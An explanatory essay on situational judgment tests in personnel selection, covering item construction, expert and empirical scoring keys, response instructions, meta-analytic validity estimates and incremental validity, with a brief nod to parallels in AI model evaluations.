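# Predictive validity without a coherent construct in situational judgment tests and AI safety evaluations

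## What situational judgment tests are and what it means for a test to be valid

A situational judgment test describes work situations and scores people on how they choose among or rate possible responses. Employers, medical schools and armies use them to help decide whom to hire, admit or promote. The scores predict job performance modestly well, but psychologists disagree about what the scores measure and how much it matters. Some think predicting performance is enough to justify using a test. Others think that unless a test measures a defined quality, nobody can interpret its scores or trust them once conditions change.

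### One item, from scenario to score

Consider an invented item for a job in a hospital pharmacy's stockroom:

> Your shift is about to end. A delivery of medicines came in this afternoon, and you notice that a colleague signed it off as counted without counting it. The colleague has gone home. The night team will start using the stock in an hour. A count would take you forty minutes.
>
> A. Stay and count the delivery.
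> B. Tell the night team that nobody has counted the delivery.
> C. Report the colleague to the manager this evening.
> D. Speak to the colleague tomorrow morning.

None of the four options is absurd, which is what item writers aim for. Sullivan, Whetzel and McCloy's *Literature Summary* (2019), a guide to test development for the US Air Force, advises writers to drop plainly wrong options and to put only one action in each option. It also warns against scenarios where the best move is to get more information, because everybody spots that answer.

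Reasonable people could differ about the stockroom, so the "right" answer has to come from somewhere. Usually it comes from experts. A panel of people who know the work (at least fifteen, by Sullivan and colleagues' rule of thumb) rates how effective each option is, say from 1 to 7, and the average ratings become the scoring key. Candidates then rate the same options, and the scorer adds up how far they land from the experts. With made-up numbers for two candidates, Priya and Tom:

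| Option | Experts' average | Priya | Distance | Tom | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Count it | 6.1 | 7 | 0.9 | 4 | 2.1 |
| B. Tell the night team | 5.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| C. Report the colleague | 3.4 | 5 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| D. Wait until morning | 2.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Total | | | 3.0 | | 7.0 |

Priya does better, since a smaller total means closer agreement with the key. Many tests use a simpler format in which candidates pick only the best and the worst option. In this example, the key would be A as best and D as worst. Priya would get both right. Tom, who likes B most and C least, would get neither, even though his view of B was close to the experts'.

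A test developer can also create a scoring key without experts. To build this kind of key, called an empirical key, the developer gives the items to current employees and awards credit for the answers that correlate with good performance ratings. If the best stockroom workers tended to choose D, the developer would give credit for D without needing to explain why it was the better answer. Keys derived from a psychological theory also exist but are rare, partly because few situational judgment tests are based on one.

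Test designers also choose whether to ask candidates what they *should* do or what they *would* do, and the choice matters a good deal. Psychologists call these two wordings response instructions. Should-do instructions draw on a candidate's knowledge of what works, while would-do instructions draw on the candidate's own habits. Tom might know that someone ought to count the medicines and also know that, at the end of a long shift, he would go home. If he answered honestly, he would get different scores under the two instructions. If he badly wanted the job, he might claim that he would count the medicines and get the same score under both.

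### From the 1920s to the low-fidelity simulation

*Situational judgment tests* (Whetzel and McDaniel, 2009) mentions an 1873 civil service examination that asked would-be trade-mark examiners how they would handle a bank's application to protect a device on its notes, without giving them a list of options. The first widely used test with options was probably one part of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test of the 1920s. By 1937 critics were already questioning what that test measured, because its scores barely correlated with other measures of supposedly social attributes. US Army psychologists tried the format on soldiers in the Second World War, and from the 1940s test developers built versions to identify people who might make good supervisors.

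The modern history of situational judgment tests starts with a 1990 study by the psychologists Motowidlo, Dunnette and Carter. According to *Situational Judgment Tests* (Lievens and Motowidlo, 2015), the study grew out of a consulting project whose clients wanted a pencil-and-paper supplement to a structured job interview. Employers already had realistic simulations, such as assessment centres, where candidates act out work tasks in front of trained observers, but these were expensive to run. The 1990 team wanted to know "how much fidelity is necessary before a simulation can become usefully predictive". Fidelity here means how closely a simulation resembles the job. They reduced the simulation to a written situation and a choice of best and worst responses, and called the result a low-fidelity simulation.

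The reasoning behind the test was that people behave consistently, so a small sample of how someone handles work situations now should help forecast how they will handle them later. The team tried the test on managers from seven companies and found correlations from the .20s to the .40s with various measures of job performance. Motowidlo and Tippins (1993) later found an average correlation of .25 in one of the two studies in *Further Studies of the Low-Fidelity Simulation in the Form of a Situational Inventory*.

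The qualities the designers had in mind, including leadership, sensitivity, thoroughness and drive, were kinds of performance they wanted to predict. They did not design the test to measure any particular psychological attribute, and wrote only that "it might be interesting eventually to discover" which attributes went with the behaviour it sampled. Twenty-five years later, Lievens and Motowidlo (lead author of the 1990 study) repeated another psychologist's description of the tests as "psychometric alchemy". They thought the field had many methods for making tests but little theory of why the tests worked.

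### What a correlation of .2 or .3 is worth

A test's criterion is the outcome it is meant to predict. For job tests this is usually a supervisor's rating of performance, though it could be sales, grades or accidents. The usual measure of how well scores track a criterion is the correlation coefficient, written *r*. Researchers compute it by expressing each person's test score and performance as distances above or below average, in standard deviations (the standard unit of spread). They then multiply the two numbers for each person and average the products. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation.

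The correlation *r* also gives a simple way to forecast job performance. If the relation is a straight line, the best guess about someone's performance is *r* times their test score, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. With *r* = .3, candidates who score two standard deviations above the mean on the test should average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on the job.

A correlation this low is a weak basis for judging one person, but it can improve hiring across a group. Suppose 100 people apply to the pharmacy for 20 jobs, and half of them would be good at the work. If the manager picks at random, about 10 of the 20 hires will be good. If the manager hires the 20 highest scorers on a test with a correlation of .2, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 12 will be good. A correlation of .3 would raise that to about 13, and a perfect test would raise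 it to 20. Even at .3, about 37 of the 80 rejected applicants would have done the job well, and if two applicants were picked at random, the higher scorer would be the better worker about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The same test looks much more useful to an employer that hires on a large scale. Someone filling a thousand posts at that rate would end up with nearly 170 more good workers than if they had hired by lottery. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), reviewing 85 years of research on hiring, stressed that better prediction means substantially more output from the people hired. But the comparison with a lottery overstates the test's benefit, since few employers hire that way. An employer needs to know how much the test adds to the interview or ability test already in use, which psychologists call incremental validity. A test can correlate well with performance and still have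 almost no incremental validity if it repeats information the employer already has.

### How researchers get the number

Researchers can run the study in two ways. In a predictive design, they test applicants and later measure how well those who were hired perform. In a concurrent design, they test current employees and collect performance ratings at about the same time. Concurrent studies are quicker, and Whetzel and McDaniel note that most research on situational judgment tests uses them. People often use the term "predictive validity" for both designs, although a concurrent study does not forecast anything.

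Current employees commonly hear that their answers are for research and will not affect their careers, so they have little reason to distort them. Applicants have an obvious reason to distort theirs, so Whetzel and McDaniel warn that some of their own conclusions may not hold for applicants.

Predictive studies have a different problem, called range restriction, because researchers see outcomes only for the applicants who were selected. If the pharmacy hires the top 20 scorers, it never learns how the other 80 would have done, and the 20 it can observe all have similar scores. Under the assumptions of the example above, a correlation of .30 among all applicants would shrink to about .15 among those hired. Researchers therefore adjust observed correlations upwards to estimate the correlation in the whole applicant pool.

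Researchers disagree about how far to adjust. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argue that their field, including themselves, had been correcting too much. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants, and the right correction raises the observed correlation by about two thirds. In a concurrent study, the employees were hired some other way, perhaps by interview, so their scores on the new test vary almost as much as applicants' scores would. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the correction in these studies should generally be below 10%. Reviewers had often taken large corrections from predictive studies and applied them to all studies. A published validity figure is therefore partly an observation and partly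 an estimate of what researchers could not observe, and it is useful to know how much of the figure is estimated.

### Reliability, and what the score stands for

Reliability is the consistency of scores. If a test is reliable, Priya would get roughly the same result if she took it again next month or took a second version of it. Scores that vary at random cannot predict much. The most direct check is to test people twice, but researchers more often report coefficient alpha, which rises when people who do well on one item also tend to do well on the others.

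Alpha is a poor guide to the reliability of situational judgment tests. In the stockroom item, one candidate might rate option B highly because she is quick to see what could go wrong overnight, another because he is conscientious. A single answer can reflect both traits, and the next item may draw on something else. Psychologists call such a test heterogeneous. Its items need not correlate with each other, so alpha comes out low even when people would get much the same total on a second attempt. Sullivan and colleagues cite a review of studies published since 1990 in which alpha averaged .57 across 129 samples. Scores from repeated testing correlated .61 on average, but only eight samples had them, so the evidence for that figure is thin. Neither figure is high for a test that decides who gets a job.

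A construct is the attribute that a score is taken to represent, such as conscientiousness or general cognitive ability. Construct validity is the degree to which people can interpret the score as reflecting the construct it is said to measure. A method is a way of measuring constructs. An interview, for example, is a method that an interviewer can use to assess honesty or knowledge of plumbing. The National Research Council's *Situations and Situational Judgment Tests* (2015) classifies situational judgment tests as methods, as do Whetzel and McDaniel. If that is right, different situational judgment tests can measure different constructs, and an average drawn from many of them may not describe the one an employer has bought.

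It is often hard to say what even a single situational judgment test measures. Factor analysis, a statistical search for clusters of related answers, typically recovers the five traits that a standard personality questionnaire was built around, but on a situational judgment test it seldom finds clusters that anyone can name. According to Whetzel and McDaniel, when nobody can say exactly what a test measures, it is difficult to explain why the test predicts performance, and it may be difficult to build another that works as well.

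### Three questions about any test

Much of the argument about these tests becomes easier to follow once three questions are kept apart:

1. Does the score predict the criterion?
2. What does the score measure?
3. Is a particular use of the score justified?

Answering one question about a test's validity does not settle the others. In *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity*, Lievens, Sackett and Buyse (2009) randomly gave 2,184 candidates for medical college either should-do or would-do instructions, with the same test content. Scores from the should-do version correlated more highly with cognitive ability, so the two sets of scores did not reflect quite the same thing. Yet they predicted the criterion equally well. For prediction alone, there is no reason to prefer either version, but interpreting the scores requires explaining why their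 correlations with cognitive ability differ.

The two instructions may differ less in practice than their wording suggests. Average scores were about the same under both, and Sullivan and colleagues suspect that candidates competing for a place treat "what would you do?" as "what should you do?". Still, the correlation with ability changed with the instruction, while predictive validity stayed about the same.

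Whether a use of a test is justified also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, what the alternative is, and how scores differ between groups. A correlation of .3 may be a fair basis for sorting a thousand applicants about whom an employer knows little else, but it would be a terrible basis for firing a particular employee. According to figures that the National Research Council cites, White test-takers in the United States score on average 0.38 standard deviations above Black test-takers on situational judgment tests, and about 1.0 above them on traditional cognitive ability tests. An employer might reasonably accept slightly worse prediction in return for the smaller gap.

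The *Standards*, which three American educational and psychological associations issue jointly, give the official definition of validity as how far evidence and theory "support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses". Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, welcomes this definition because it treats the meaning and use of scores as one idea instead of two. On that view, an employer cannot just cite a correlation, because even "people with high scores will tend to do well here" is an interpretation that needs support. The two camps disagree about how much more the employer must be able to say. The same questions arise for tests of AI models. Researchers put a model in a described or staged situation, score its response, and use the score to judge how the model will behave in real use, often without agreeing on what lasting property, if any, the score reflects.

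## How well the tests predict job performance

The average correlation between situational judgment test scores and job performance is about .20, or about .26 after correction for unreliable performance ratings. Both camps accept these figures. They come from meta-analyses, which pool many studies and usually give larger samples more weight.

### From .34 to .26

*Use of situational judgment tests to predict job performance* (McDaniel, Morgeson and colleagues, 2001) estimated an average corrected correlation of .34 between test scores and job performance, based on 102 correlations covering 10,640 people. *Situational Judgment Tests, Response Instructions, and Validity* (McDaniel, Hartman, Whetzel and Grubb, 2007) found a lower estimate of .26, based on 118 correlations covering 24,756 people.

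The extra data probably explain most of the drop. The 2007 pool had only 16 more correlations than the 2001 pool but more than twice as many people. If the 2007 team kept all the earlier samples, the ones they added were large, at almost 900 people each, and had an average corrected correlation of only about .20. Small studies may also have inflated the 2001 average, because chance produces some very high correlations in small samples, and researchers are more likely to publish those than the very low ones.

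The average observed correlation in 2007 was .20. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this noise lowers any correlation with their ratings. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses .60 as a typical reliability. Dividing .20 by the square root of .60 gives .26. This accounts for the whole increase, so the .26 doesn't seem to include any correction for range restriction.

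The correlation may vary widely around the average of .26. The 2007 team reported an 80% credibility interval of .13 to .39, meaning they expected the true correlation to fall within that range in 80% of settings, below it in 10%, and above it in 10%. A confidence interval, by contrast, describes uncertainty about the average itself. In the pharmacy example, a lottery would give the manager about 10 good workers among 20 hires. A test at the bottom of the credibility interval would give about 11 and one at the top about 14, so an employer who buys a test because of the average doesn't know which result to expect.

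Lievens and Motowidlo report that tests predict better when developers start from a careful analysis of the job, ask less detailed questions and present the situations on video. They also note that most of the studies behind both meta-analyses are concurrent, so the .26 mostly describes people who already have the job.

### Revised estimates since 2022

In 2022, Sackett and colleagues argued that their field had been overcorrecting for range restriction, and they lowered the validity estimates for many well-known hiring methods. The estimate for situational judgment tests stayed at .26. The table compares some of the new estimates with those that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998, before any meta-analysis of situational judgment tests existed. The last column gives the low end of the 80% credibility interval.

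| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Situational judgment test, should-do | – | .26 | .13 |
| Situational judgment test, would-do | – | .26 | .11 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .31 | .21 | .02 |
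| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |

Situational judgment tests now compare better with cognitive ability tests because estimates of how well ability predicts job performance have fallen. In 1998 ability tests seemed to predict performance about twice as well as situational judgment tests do. The gap is now small and may have reversed. Sackett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Griebe and others of 113 studies from this century, in which ability correlated only .16 with job performance as observed and .23 after correction. The earlier ability data were all at least fifty years old and came largely from manufacturing. Griebe's team suggest that jobs now depend more on teamwork and other things that ability predicts less well. Ability is still a very strong predictor of how well people learn in training.

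Oh, Le and Roth objected to the new approach to correction, arguing that range restriction can be serious in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but mainly when the employer originally hired using a measure that correlated above .70 with the new test and took no more than one applicant in ten. They think few of the studies in these meta-analyses met both conditions. If they are wrong, the true figure for situational judgment tests is somewhat higher than .26.

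In a single-response test, a simpler version of the format, people read a description of one thing a worker did and rate how effective it was, so the developer doesn't need to write a set of options. *The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests* (Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 20 studies covering 3,685 people, found an average correlation with job performance of .18 before correction and .20 after. That is close to the result for the ordinary format, although most of these studies took place in laboratories where nothing depended on the score.

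### Different correlates, same validity

The most puzzling result in this literature is about response instructions. The 2007 study examined how should-do and would-do tests each correlated with cognitive ability and the Big Five, the five broad traits that most personality questionnaires measure. The table gives corrected correlations for ability and the three traits where the instructions made the clearest difference. The other two traits, extraversion and openness to experience, had weaker relations with the tests overall.

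| Correlation of test scores with | Should-do tests | Would-do tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive ability | .35 | .19 |
| Agreeableness | .19 | .37 |
| Conscientiousness | .24 | .34 |
| Emotional stability | .12 | .35 |
| Job performance | .26 | .26 |

Should-do scores are more like ability test scores, and would-do scores are more like personality questionnaire scores, but the two predict job performance equally well.

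Should-do and would-do tests predict performance equally well despite their different correlates, possibly because each overlaps with a different mix of attributes that predict performance. As a rough check, suppose that a test predicts performance only because its scores overlap with ability and these three personality traits, and that the four attributes are unrelated to each other. To get the test's expected correlation with performance, each attribute's correlation with the test is multiplied by its correlation with performance, and the results are added. Using the 2022 estimates for performance (.31 for ability, .21 for conscientiousness, .10 for agreeableness and .09 for emotional stability), the sum is about .19 for should-do tests and .20 for would-do tests. More than half of the should-do total comes from ability, while most of the would-do total comes from personality.

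So two quite different mixtures can produce nearly the same validity. Both sums fall short of .26, and the shortfall would be larger if the calculation accounted for overlap among the three traits. The scores may therefore also reflect something that helps predict performance but that neither ability tests nor personality questionnaires measure. The calculation can't identify it, and because the inputs are so rough, the shortfall could partly be error.

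The table doesn't show what the tests measure. Even its highest correlation, .37, means that would-do scores and agreeableness share only about 14% of their variance (the square of the correlation). Lievens and Motowidlo say that correlations of this size are too low to show that the tests measure these traits. They add that nobody had a theory of which traits should correlate with the scores, so the correlations couldn't confirm or refute anything.

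The comparison is also confounded, because tests with different instructions usually differ in other ways, such as the situations they describe and the jobs they are for. A cleaner comparison uses the same items and changes only the instructions. When the 2007 team restricted their analysis to such cases, validity was .26 for should-do instructions and .12 for would-do instructions. Taken at face value, this difference means the instructions matter a great deal for prediction after all.

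But the .12 comes from only three samples totaling 290 people, few enough that chance alone can easily move a correlation by that much in either direction. The National Research Council, citing the same meta-analysis, described validity as similar when content was the same, and that reading is defensible with so little data. The much larger medical college experiment by Lievens, Sackett and Buyse is stronger evidence for equal validity, though its candidates may have treated the two questions as one. Equal validity is fairly well supported for real selection, but less certain for people who have no reason to present themselves well.

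### What the test adds to measures already in use

Suppose the pharmacy already gives applicants a cognitive ability test. The value of adding a situational judgment test depends on three correlations: how well ability predicts performance (*r*₁), how well the new test predicts it (*r*₂), and how strongly the two tests correlate with each other (*r*₁₂). If the employer weights the two scores in the best possible way, the correlation between the combined score and performance is *R*, where

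*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

The 2007 team used observed correlations with job performance of .25 for ability and .20 for the situational judgment test, and a correlation of .32 between the two. The squared multiple correlation is (.25² + .20² − 2 × .25 × .20 × .32) / (1 − .32²) = .0705 / .8976 = .0785, and its square root is .28. Adding the situational judgment test to ability therefore raises the correlation with job performance by .03, from .25 to .28.

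The gain is small because the two tests partly overlap. A correlation of .32 with ability is typical of should-do tests. The National Research Council gives .17 for would-do tests, and with that figure the formula raises *R* to .30, a gain of .05. So the two kinds of test predict equally well on their own, but would-do tests add more for an employer that already tests ability. For an employer that already uses a personality questionnaire, this advantage should shrink or reverse. What a test correlates with therefore matters in practice even to someone who cares only about prediction.

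On the assumptions of the pharmacy example, a gain of .03 would mean about 17 more good workers for every thousand posts filled.

The calculation also depends on the .25 for ability, which now looks high. With the .16 that Griebe's team observed in recent studies, and the other two numbers unchanged, the combined *R* is .22 and the situational judgment test adds .06. The situational judgment test would then be the better predictor, and the ability test would add little to it.

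The gain was smaller when the 2007 team started from ability and all of the Big Five. Adding a situational judgment test then raised *R* by only .01 to .02. Lievens and Motowidlo describe this result as 1% to 2% of additional variance, but explained variance is the square of *R*. A rise in *R* from .30 to .32, for example, adds 1.2 percentage points of explained variance, and a rise from .30 to .31 adds only 0.6.

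A National Research Council committee was more positive. It saw the tests' consistent contribution beyond ability and personality measures as a reason for the US Army to invest in research on them, and cited studies of job applicants and college admissions in which the tests improved prediction. But it too called the gains "often modest", and said they depend on the type of test, the outcome and the other measures in use.

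The weakest result for situational judgment tests comes from Sackett and colleagues, who calculated how much weight each of six hiring methods should get in the combined score that best predicts job performance. Structured interviews got .39, integrity tests .28, biodata (scored questions about a person's background) .26, ability tests .23, conscientiousness −.04 and the situational judgment test −.13. If two candidates were equal on the other five measures, the formula would predict slightly worse performance from the one with the higher situational judgment score.

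The weight is negative because the test overlaps with the other measures, and once the formula accounts for that overlap, the rest of the score has a slightly negative relation with performance. This doesn't mean that good judgment makes people worse at their jobs. The calculation also combines correlations from separate meta-analyses, so the weight could shift if a few of them are inaccurate, though it was already negative, at −.09, with the older validity estimates. These results give an employer already using the other five methods little reason to add a situational judgment test, but they don't justify marking candidates down for good answers.

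However, few employers use all five. Structured interviews are hard to run with thousands of applicants, which is when a cheap written test is most attractive. Ability tests are also easier to replace than psychologists had thought. In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024) studied combinations of the same six methods and concluded that leaving out ability tests generally reduces validity little or not at all, while substantially reducing the disadvantage to Black applicants.

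### Do tests aimed at one attribute predict better?

If tests predict job performance because they measure something definite, one might expect a test of a single attribute to predict better than one that mixes several. Christian, Edwards and Bradley (2010), in *Situational Judgment Tests: Constructs Assessed and a Meta-Analysis of Their Criterion-Related Validities*, tried to sort the literature this way, but had difficulty because many studies didn't report what their test was supposed to measure. They had to classify the tests by content instead. The most common subjects were leadership and interpersonal skills.

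Tests of teamwork and leadership correlated relatively strongly with overall job performance. Christian and colleagues also found that prediction improved when the attribute tested matched the part of the job being predicted, as when a test of interpersonal skills predicts how someone treats colleagues. This finding gives some support to construct-based tests, but it rests on a small number of studies.

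In the same meta-analysis, however, tests of interpersonal skills correlated .21 with the interpersonal side of job performance and .25 with the technical side, according to the National Research Council. A test that measured only interpersonal skill should predict the interpersonal side better. The correlations could arise either because the tests measure something broader than their labels suggest or because supervisors who like a worker rate everything about that worker highly.

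A test that mixes several skills might predict job performance well because performance also depends on a mixture of skills. A stockroom worker, for example, has to be careful, notice problems and get on with the night team. Guenole, Chernyshenko and Weekley, in *On Designing Construct Driven Situational Judgment Tests*, accept that heterogeneous items may help to predict such a mixed outcome, but they object that the resulting scores are hard to interpret and of little use for feedback. A manager can't coach someone on a low total without knowing which skill it reflects.

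*Different paths, same destination?* (2025) is a rare direct comparison of two ways to build a test. The same people took two tests of cross-cultural competence, the ability to work well with people from other cultures. One test was built by sampling situations from work and the other by starting from a definition of the attribute. Scores on both correlated with how people rated their own cross-cultural competence and with how well they had adapted to life abroad. Only the work-sampling test explained how team members rated each other's performance in multicultural teams. The test built from a definition was also more vulnerable to people giving answers that made them look good. This is one study of one attribute, so it can't show that work sampling is better in general.

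Sackett and colleagues also note that, across hiring methods, the top-ranked ones, such as structured interviews and job knowledge tests, are specific to particular jobs and tend to predict performance better than general measures of ability or personality. But this compares different methods, so it doesn't show whether a situational judgment test would predict better or worse if its developer aimed it at one attribute.

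Single-response tests have an average coefficient alpha of .82 in the meta-analysis by Martín-Raugh and colleagues, compared with .46 for ordinary situational judgment tests in a meta-analysis that Guenole and colleagues cite. People who do well on one single-response item therefore tend to do well on the others, as you would expect if the items drew on the same knowledge, though a high alpha doesn't prove that they do. Yet these more consistent tests predict job performance only about as well as ordinary ones.

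## The case for using a test because it predicts

Some psychologists argue that if test scores predict which applicants will do the job well, an employer has good reason to use them and can leave researchers to work out the psychological processes behind them. On this view, it matters little that nobody can say what a situational judgment test measures.

Two arguments support using a test because it predicts, and they need different evidence. The first is that the test resembles the job, so a candidate's answers are a small sample of the behaviour the employer wants to predict. The second is that scores have correlated with performance in the past, whatever the test looks like.

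### Samples and signs

The classic statement of the resemblance argument is a 1968 article by the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell. They objected to treating tests as "signs, or indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways" (quoted in Smith, 1991, *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*) and wanted psychologists to use them as "samples of the characteristic behavior of individuals" instead.

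Suppose the pharmacy wants to know whether Priya will be careful with deliveries. A conscientiousness questionnaire provides a sign, from which the manager has to infer a trait and then infer how she will handle stock. Watching her count a delivery provides a sample, which requires only one inference, from how she handled this delivery to how she will handle others. The manager doesn't have to decide whether her care came from conscientiousness, pride in her work or fear of the boss.

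Wernimont and Campbell relied on behavioural consistency, their term for the idea that past performance best predicts future performance. They advised employers to look first for examples of the required behaviour in an applicant's work history, and to set a work sample or simulation if there were none. Many interviewers now do something similar. Texas Wesleyan University's textbook chapter *Predictors Where Uncertainty Surrounds the Constructs* describes interviews in which applicants recall a time when they could not finish one task without neglecting another. Interviewers give more credit to answers that resemble what successful employees do.

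In the 1970s the psychologist Asher proposed that prediction improves with "point-to-point correspondence", meaning that the test's features match the job's one for one. According to Lievens and Motowidlo, this idea became the main theoretical basis for situational judgment tests.

The early evidence for work sample tests looked very good. Asher and Sciarrino reviewed more than 60 studies of them in 1974. Smith reports that 43% of the correlations with job proficiency were .50 or higher for hands-on tests, such as repairing a gearbox, compared with 21% for tests built around language or people, such as writing business letters. But Roth and colleagues (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, criticised the 1974 review for, among other things, mixing very different kinds of test. The 2022 estimate of work samples' validity is only .33, which is still respectable.

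Individual studies disagree about whether tests that resemble the job predict performance. In a 1972 study that Smith describes, maintenance mechanics in a food company installed pulleys, repaired a gearbox and did two other tasks from their trade. Their scores correlated with supervisors' ratings of their tool use, accuracy and overall mechanical ability, while none of the written tests they took correlated significantly with any of these ratings. A 1971 study of sewing machine operators used three tests that closely copied shirt-making, including one on a slowed-down production machine. Scores on these tests correlated −.02, −.06 and −.08 with the operators' piece-rate earnings. Smith suggests that earnings may have been a poor measure of skill, but the result shows that a test's close resemblance to the job doesn't guarantee that it predicts.

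A test can also match its criterion too closely. Robertson and Kandola reviewed 60 work-sample tests in 1982 and found that tests of situational decision making had a median validity of .28. The median rose to .75 when the criterion was performance in an assessment centre instead. They warned that correlations between two such similar tests measure reliability. An employer would still have to show that either test was related to the job.

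When work samples predict well, the reason may be something other than their resemblance to the job. Asher and Sciarrino themselves suggested that work samples might measure people's working methods, or the way several aptitudes combine on a complex task. They might also identify people with more experience. Which explanation is right may not matter to an employer choosing among trained mechanics, but it probably should matter to one choosing school leavers to train, because a test that rewards experience could pass over those with the most aptitude.

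### Why a mixture of items can predict better

*Further Considerations in SJT Development* (Borneman, 2016) defended a criterion-centred way of building situational judgment tests, which starts from the performance to be predicted. Borneman, who worked for a personnel-testing company, was replying to Lievens and Motowidlo, who wanted developers to start from a defined construct. He called their framework excellent but thought items sampling different parts of a job could sometimes predict performance better than items aimed at one construct.

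A stockroom worker, for example, can get on well with the night team and still be careless with deliveries. A test whose items all measured teamwork would miss this.

A standard formula shows how much a mixture can help. Suppose a test has *k* items, each item correlates *v* with job performance on average, and any two items correlate *c* with each other on average. If every item has the same weight and the same spread of scores, the correlation between the total score and performance is

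validity = *kv* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c*)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the items' correlations with performance, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the total score. Each item adds 1 to the variance of the total, and each pair of items adds more if the two correlate, because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Overlap between items therefore spreads out the total scores without adding information about performance.

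A test might have 25 items that each correlate .08 with performance, which is too little for any of them to be useful alone. The numerator of the validity formula is then 25 × .08 = 2. If the items correlate .05 with each other, the denominator is √(25 + 600 × .05) = √55 = 7.4, and the test's validity is .27. If they correlate .30, the denominator is √205 = 14.3, and the validity falls to .14. Coefficient alpha rises as the items correlate more, because for items like these it equals *kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*), where *k* is the number of items and *c* is their correlation with each other.

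| Average correlation between items | Alpha, 25 items | Validity, 25 items | Validity, 50 items | Validity limit as items are added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .05 | .57 | .27 | .30 | .36 |
| .30 | .91 | .14 | .14 | .15 |

The second test is far superior by the usual standards of test construction, but it predicts about half as well as the first. Adding items barely improves its predictions, because the new items mostly repeat the old ones. The first test's alpha of .57 happens to equal the average that Sullivan and colleagues cite for real situational judgment tests. An employer who rejected the first test for its low alpha and bought the second would make worse hires.

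This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that item validities stay at .08 when the items become more alike. If the 25 items in the second test all measure a single attribute, that attribute must correlate only about .15 with performance, and no sensible developer would choose it. With an alpha of .91, a test of conscientiousness, which has an estimated correlation of .21 with performance, would have a validity of about .20. A test of cognitive ability, which has an estimated correlation of .31, would have a validity of about .30 and would beat the mixture. The items in the second test would need an average validity of about .15 to match the first.

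The single-response tests that Martín-Raugh and colleagues reviewed are weak evidence that items aimed at one attribute have higher validities. These tests have an average alpha of .82. If each item's validity stayed fixed, raising a 25-item test's alpha from .57 to .82 would reduce the test's validity by about a third. Yet single-response tests predict performance about as well as ordinary ones. The two sets of tests differ in too many ways for this to settle the question, but it suggests that more consistent items can also be more valid.

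The formula shows that a low alpha is not a reason to reject a test that predicts, and that a developer who discards items just because they don't correlate with the others may be reducing the test's validity. It doesn't show that mixtures generally predict better than tests of a single attribute. The case for a mixture is strongest when job performance has many parts and no single attribute predicts most of them.

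### Scoring keys chosen by correlation

An empirical key is the extreme case of the argument from correlation. It credits whichever answers correlated with good performance, even if the questions don't resemble the job. By the 1920s, American life insurance companies were scoring application forms this way, giving points for facts about an applicant's life that had correlated with successful selling. These forms were an early kind of biodata.

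The most famous test of this kind is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which Hathaway and McKinley developed around 1940 to help diagnose psychiatric patients. They compared the answers of patients who had a particular diagnosis with those of non-patients, mostly hospital visitors, and kept the items that separated the two groups. Some of these items, such as one asking whether the person enjoyed detective stories, had no obvious connection with illness. Paul Meehl, also at Minnesota, defended the method in 1945. He argued that an answer is a piece of behaviour, that psychologists have to discover what it correlates with, and that it need not be a true report about the person.

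The main danger is that a test may appear to predict performance only by chance. Suppose an employer tries 200 questions on 100 employees, and none of the questions has any real relation to performance. The 25 questions with the strongest correlations, in either direction, will average about .20 in size by luck. Scored together, they will correlate about .7 with the performance of those 100 employees. Among the next 100 employees, the expected correlation is zero.

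In 1948, the psychologist Albert Kurtz reported an attempt to identify good life insurance managers from their responses to inkblots. The scoring key used 32 features of the responses and correctly classified 79 of the 80 managers it was developed on. Among 41 new managers, its correlation with success was about zero. An empirical key is worth very little until it has been cross-validated, meaning checked on people whose responses were not used to create it.

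Genuine relations can also be hard to detect. A researcher needs a sample of about 1,200 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an item's true correlation of .08 from zero. Few employers have that many people in one job.

Some keys have held up well when developers had enough data. In 1990, Rothstein and colleagues reported on a biodata questionnaire for first-line supervisors, using data from about 11,000 people in 79 organisations. Its developers had kept items that worked across organisations, and the resulting scores predicted performance in organisations generally. Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that biodata with empirical keys had an average validity of .38, compared with .22 for biodata scored by developers' judgment. This is strong evidence that scoring based on data can predict better than scoring based on theory.

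The MMPI's record is more mixed. Its scales distinguished patients from other people, but patients with one diagnosis often scored high on the scales for several others, so clinicians could not use the test to tell diagnoses apart as its designers had hoped. Instead, clinicians learned to interpret patterns across scales by studying which kinds of patients produced them. Items with no obvious connection to illness tended to do worse in later studies than items with an obvious one. Revisers eventually rebuilt the scales around more distinct attributes.

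Assessment centres are a different sort of precedent, because their designers did intend to measure particular attributes. Assessors watch candidates in several exercises, such as a group discussion and a pile of paperwork, and rate them on dimensions like leadership and planning. If the ratings measured those dimensions, a candidate's leadership ratings should agree across exercises. In 1982, Sackett and Dreher found that in three organisations' centres, ratings of different dimensions in the same exercise agreed more closely than ratings of the same dimension in different exercises, so the assessors seemed to be recording how well each exercise had gone.

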